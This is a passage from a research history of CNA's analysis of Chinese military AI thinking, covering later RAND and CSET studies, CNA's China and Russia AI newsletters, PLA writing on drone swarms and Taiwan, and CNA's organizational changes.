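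The contracts describe much more ordinary uses of AI than the articles do. In 2020, when some officers were writing about decisions made in milliseconds, the PLA seemed to be buying AI mostly for intelligence analysis, predicting when equipment would need repair, information warfare, and navigation and target recognition in unmanned vehicles. Fedasiuk and colleagues also found that laboratories linked to the military were working on automatic target recognition and fire control, so the serious reservations about autonomous weapons that some officers expressed in PLA Daily evidently did not hold back the research.

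A contract is better evidence of capability than an article because the buyer has committed money. But the public notices gave little detail about how anyone would use the equipment, the researchers had to define AI broadly enough to include most things labeled "intelligent", and they could not see secret purchases. Contracts also contain little about how officers expect to fight, so the newspaper articles Pollpeter and Kerrigan studied are a better source on that subject.

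### What has held since 2021

Two studies from early 2026 can be used to check how well the findings have held up. At RAND, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *The People’s Liberation Army’s Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed more than 100 articles from January 2024 to July 2025, drawing on 16 academic journals as well as news and commentary. At CSET, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China’s Military AI Wish List*, used more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA sent to possible suppliers in 2023 and 2024, and read a large part of them by hand.

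The finding about data has held up well, but data has gone from being a slogan in 2021 to a practical problem. Wang and colleagues found that researchers complained of too little real-world data, especially for underwater operations and air combat, and proposed common standards and artificial data to make up for it. The weaknesses that Pollpeter and Kerrigan listed also recur, and PLA authors now worry as well about hidden backdoors, AI systems that generate false information, and officers who see only the options the software presents.

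The majority view on human control seems to have lasted too. Takagi found that some writers in the 2023 articles still called people the decisive factor, while others expected AI to dominate battlefield decisions in a later phase. Wang and colleagues found proposals to teach officers how to question AI and understand its limits, which would make little sense if the PLA expected to remove officers from decisions soon.

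Interest in the cognitive domain has led to procurement requests. Probasco and colleagues describe a request for a system to produce deepfakes, which are convincing fake images, video or audio. The system was to collect source material in at least ten languages and replace people's faces in videos. Another request was for a language model to gather information about the targets of influence campaigns.

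The promise of faster decisions remains largely unproven. RAND found many papers on using AI to speed up the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, but only conceptual discussion of faster OODA loops, with no published results, though it did cite a Chinese state television report from January 2026 that one operator could control more than 200 drones in researchers' tests. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, thought that AI-enabled command was still distant and that outsiders could not reliably measure how much AI the PLA had put into its forces. The procurement requests show what the PLA wanted, but not whether it received anything that worked.

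Some of the 2021 findings are now out of date:

- No article in the CNA sample proposed AI as a remedy for the "five incapables", the PLA's name for officers' failings such as being unable to judge a situation or make an operational decision. Probasco and colleagues now describe software that helps commanders decide as especially important to the PLA for this reason. The requests show the demand for such software more clearly than they show the motive.
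- Pollpeter and Kerrigan expected cognitive warfare to give the Strategic Support Force a larger role. China dissolved that force in April 2024 and set up an Information Support Force to run the military's networks.
- The sample ends two years before ChatGPT, and the paper mentions language processing only in passing. By 2023 PLA Daily was discussing language models for planning, training and disinformation, and the procurement requests include models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.
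- The absence of doctrine is less clear than it was. Probasco and colleagues cite the Pentagon's description of "multi-domain precision warfare" as China's core operational concept. It calls for AI to help find and strike the weak points in an enemy's military system.

The evidence on escalation is mixed. Takagi found articles that warned of unintended first strikes and of crises moving faster than political leaders could follow. Neither appeared in the CNA sample as an escalation risk, and Wang and colleagues also found little about escalation in the later literature. They suggest that PLA authors may not be interested in the subject, write about it only in restricted journals, or leave it to civilian experts.

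## The China AI newsletter and the later reorganization, 2021 to 2026

CNA started a newsletter, *The China AI and Autonomy Report*, within weeks of publishing Pollpeter and Kerrigan's paper. In the first issue, dated November 2, 2021, CNA advertised the paper and promised news every two weeks on AI and autonomy in China.

The paper examined how Chinese officers imagined future war. The newsletter also covered self-driving cars, data law, computer chips and university courses. CNA's specialists picked news items instead of coding a fixed sample, so the newsletter is a poor guide to how common a view was in the Chinese press. It was useful because Americans who couldn't read Chinese could follow developments while they were still recent.

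### How the authors built an issue

Pollpeter and Kerrigan both worked on the newsletter with a changing group of colleagues. They wrote issue 12 with April Herlevi (Kerrigan, Herlevi and Pollpeter 2022) and issue 15 with Loomis (Loomis, Pollpeter and Kerrigan 2022). Herlevi also helped write issue 14.

The newsletter summarized articles in party and military newspapers, government documents, company statements, and Western and Hong Kong reporting on China. The summaries were in English, usually a paragraph each, with references to the originals. The first issue sorted them under headings such as military and national security, industry, policy and governance, and workforce. It opened with a longer "spotlight" on the Zhuhai Airshow, China's main aerospace exhibition, which had closed on October 3.

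The China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation, a state-owned company that normally makes missiles, rockets and satellites, exhibited a line of seven drones called Feihong. CNA noted that another state company, the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, would normally dominate the drone business. It concluded that the PLA probably considered unmanned systems important and that the government was at least tacitly allowing competition.

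The FH-97 drone drew the most attention. It looked much like the XQ-58A Valkyrie, an experimental American drone meant to escort crewed aircraft and cheap enough to lose. The FH-97's maker advertised a combat radius of 1,000 kilometers and said the drone could operate fully autonomously despite enemy interference. Other exhibitors brought software to advise pilots during air combat, unmanned boats designed to work in groups, and armed ground robots.

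Most of the performance figures came from companies trying to sell their drones at the airshow. The authors wrote "advertised as" and "described as" where they could not vouch for a claim, and they noted that two of the large drones were only mockups. The issue's point about competition is stronger than any of its claims about performance, because it depends on which companies attended rather than on what they said their drones could do.

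The newsletter also pointed out disagreements between its sources. One Chinese official put the country's AI market in 2020 at about 161 billion yuan, while a report from Zhejiang province put that province's AI revenue alone at 269 billion. The newsletter did not explain the contradiction, but the two sources may have defined the AI industry differently.

The first issue was rather late with its news, perhaps because CNA had to clear the text for public release. Most of its dated items are from between September 26 and October 13. CNA published issue 2 on November 9, only a week after the first, and dated issue 3 November 18. By the following spring, the newsletter covered news much sooner.

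### Ukraine and the cognitive domain

Issue 14 of *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (Pollpeter, Herlevi and colleagues, 2022), published on May 5, 2022, summarized an opinion piece by Senior Colonel Li Minghai, a professor at the PLA's National Defense University whose name also appears in the footnotes of the 2021 paper. Li argued that cognitive warfare was the "essence" of the struggle between Russia and Ukraine, and that its tools included neuroscience, AI, big data and mass media. He thought Russia, Ukraine and Western countries had all done it well, by releasing selected statements and false information on social media.

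Li's evidence, as the newsletter reports it, was mostly statements by Vladimir Putin, Volodymyr Zelensky and other leaders. These show that governments were competing for public support, as they do in every war, but not that AI had much to do with it.

The same issue summarized five PLA Daily articles on future war. One listed seven trends, several of which closely match the 2021 sample: faster decisions, cheap swarms, and attacks on the enemy's will instead of his forces. It predicted that AI would tailor those attacks to the personality and decision-making habits of particular people, and that human soldiers would shift to supervising machines that act by themselves. It also predicted that virtual reality would forecast the outcomes of wars so well that countries might decide not to start them, an optimistic position in the earlier disagreement about whether AI makes war more likely.

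Six weeks later, issue 17 of CNA's *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2022) returned to the question of human control. It reported that an officer in the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force, had quoted Xi Jinping as saying that humans are the decisive factor in winning wars and that this will never change. Xi's words carry more authority than anything the officers wrote themselves, but they leave open how much control humans must keep. In the newsletter's paraphrase, the officer took them to mean that unmanned systems will always depend on people "to some degree", which leaves room for highly autonomous weapons.

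By August, Chinese writers had more practical material from the war. In issue 20, CNA summarized a report that Russia had shot down more than 100 Ukrainian drones by combining long-, medium- and short-range missiles with guns. The report appeared on the website of Phoenix, a Hong Kong broadcaster partly owned by the Chinese government. CNA contrasted it with a much less optimistic article from the newsletter's previous issue, which had described Russian air defenses as struggling to detect small drones and wasting expensive missiles on cheap targets. A PLA Daily writer also expected drones to remain hard to stop.

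In the next issue, dated August 25, CNA cited Taiwanese reports that Chinese drones had flown over Kinmen and other outlying islands during the exercises that followed a visit by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives. It also collected signs that both sides in Ukraine were using Chinese commercial drones, whose makers said they opposed military use.

### The earlier newsletter on Russia

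CNA's Russia specialists started an AI newsletter more than a year before the China group did. Issue 5 of CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (2020) is dated July 1, 2020, so the first issue probably appeared around May of that year. The newsletter drew on Russian-language sources and sorted the news under governance, military, corporate and education headings, with a spotlight on one subject. CNA was still publishing it in October 2021, just before the China newsletter began.

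The China newsletter had the same two-week schedule and nearly the same layout as the Russia newsletter, so the China group probably copied the format. The two groups could also easily have exchanged ideas, because Bendett, a contact for the Russia project, had been on the AI center's team with Pollpeter. But there is no direct evidence of copying.

In the China newsletter, the authors worked their opinions into the summaries, whereas the Russia newsletter had a separate paragraph headed "CNA Commentary" after each item, so a reader could easily tell the analysts' opinion from the news.

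The Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, responsible for spreading AI through the US military, sponsored the Russia newsletter. CNA described its final report on Russian AI as part of a yearlong study for that center, and CNA's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* presents the two organizations as close partners in mapping Russian research, companies and training. It is unclear who paid for the China newsletter. The same Pentagon center is a reasonable guess, but the Navy or CNA itself could also have paid for it.

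### How long the China newsletter ran

The newsletter kept to its schedule from November 2, 2021 to August 25, 2022, when 21 issues came out about 15 days apart on average. It is unclear whether it continued much beyond that.

CNA's website does not establish whether the newsletter was still being published in 2026. In May 2026 CNA's *Newsletters* still described both the China and the Russia newsletters as biweekly, but a description can stay on a website for years after a publication has stopped. A June 2026 copy of the newsletter's page, CNA's *The China AI and Autonomy Report*, has a heading for an index of issues with nothing under it, but the index may have failed to load when someone saved the copy.

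The May 2026 list also includes *PLA Update*, a monthly newsletter in which the China Studies Program summarizes Chinese media coverage of the PLA. Some news about military AI may now appear there. The list has no starting date for *PLA Update*, so it could have succeeded the AI newsletter or run alongside it.

### Drone swarms and Taiwan

Pollpeter kept up his older interests during these years. In 2023 he testified to the U.S.-China commission about space and missiles. Other members of the China group also wrote about autonomy. *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (Ditter, 2025), which CNA published that October, describes how Chinese officers and defense researchers thought about drones, especially in an invasion or blockade of Taiwan.

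Ditter used more technical sources than the newspapers Pollpeter and Kerrigan had used. He read PLA professional journals, technical journals from the defense industry and official media, mostly from 2020 to 2024. Finkelstein writes in his introduction that the paper also benefited from recent discussions with "PLA analysts". He seems to mean the PLA's own analysts, as he does when he uses the phrase in the next paragraph. If so, CNA was checking its interpretation of the written sources by talking with some of the people it was studying.

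The introduction also updates the 2021 finding about doctrine. Finkelstein wrote that PLA analysts had already decided that the age of "informatization" was over and the age of intelligent warfare had begun, but were still debating which systems, weapons and doctrine to fight with.

Ditter's central finding is that the PLA is developing autonomous swarms to help it take Taiwan. One of the main pieces of evidence is a 2020 article by authors at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, who expected swarms to play a "pivotal role" in crossing a sea and landing on an island but admitted that Chinese research on swarms was still theoretical.

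But testing was already under way. According to a 2020 Chinese report, a state electronics company had launched fixed-wing drones from a vehicle that could carry 48 of them, and had dropped others from a helicopter. In May 2021 state television reported a test of a launcher for up to 200 drones. A PLA Air Force professor called it an important step toward a "true swarm", which suggests he did not think the PLA had one yet. The 2020 test involved changing formation, watching the ground and making precision strikes. All of these would be useful in a landing on Taiwan, but also in many other operations.

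Chinese authors were particularly interested in whether swarms could overwhelm American warships. One article cited simulations by the US Naval Postgraduate School in which eight drones attacked a destroyer with the Aegis air defense system and an average of 2.8 got through. Its authors concluded that swarms could attack surface ships. Because this evidence came from early American research, it reveals more about what the PLA was reading than about what its drones could do. Ditter warned that PLA researchers search US defense publications for such weaknesses.

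The same authors worried about swarms attacking Chinese ships, above all during an invasion. They divided defense into four tasks: detecting the swarm, disabling it without destroying it, destroying it physically, and hiding from it. They closely followed American work on directed-energy and microwave weapons.

Chinese writers drew practical lessons from the war in Ukraine. A 2023 article in a government defense-industry journal noted that large drones without jamming equipment or other protection were easy to shoot down, and that armies had trouble fitting new models into their existing systems. It recommended regular drills in drone attack and defense. In 2024, writers at the Academy of Military Sciences still thought unmanned equipment was not ready to replace most soldiers, which is close to the majority view in the 2021 sample.

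The paper's evidence on money and on China's position relative to the United States is weaker. One figure, 6 billion yuan for Chinese military drones in 2023, comes from a financial report on a drone manufacturer. The figure is based on the assumption that China spends the same share of its defense budget on drones as the United States does. Several claims that China had caught up with or passed the United States appeared in publications of state-owned arms makers, which have an interest in saying so. Ditter attributed these claims to Chinese writers and cautioned that the number of drones Chinese factories make does not show what the PLA can do with them.

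The paper also took a long time to come out. Its document number contains the year 2024, Finkelstein dated his introduction February 2025, and the paper was published eight months later.

### The reorganization

Finkelstein signed that introduction as vice president in charge of CIP, so he still led the division in February 2025. By November 26, 2025, CIP's old web address led to CNA's *China Studies Program* page, which placed the program in a new Regional, Strategy, and Policy Analysis Division. CNA therefore probably made the change between February and November. Ditter's paper still named CIP in October, which may narrow the date to that autumn, but CNA could easily have left an old label on a paper that had been in preparation for so long.

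The new division brought the China and Russia specialists together. CNA had earlier listed CIP separately from the Strategy, Policy, Plans, and Programs division, which was responsible for the Russia newsletter in 2020. The Russia Studies Program is now in the same division as China Studies, according to the web address of the Russia AI project. CNA says the combined division links strategy, policy and operations, and has expertise in both "adversary analytics" and China.

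Much of the China group stayed the same. CNA still lists Kivlehan-Wise as head of the China Studies Program, and technology is one of several subjects the program covers, along with military affairs, foreign policy and economic statecraft. Finkelstein, previously listed as head of a division, appears on CNA's later pages as a Distinguished Research Fellow.

The reorganization has had no documented effect on the study of PLA AI. Having both groups in one division could make it easier to compare Chinese and Russian military AI, but they already shared a format and some colleagues before the reorganization. The reasons for the change are unclear. The Navy's budget line for the Center was shrinking at the time, so the motive may have been to save money, but this is only a guess.

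The AI center has also changed its name, at an unknown date, to the Center for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Its page now stresses helping US agencies use AI. The center already had a similar mission in 2017, which was to help American forces use the technology.
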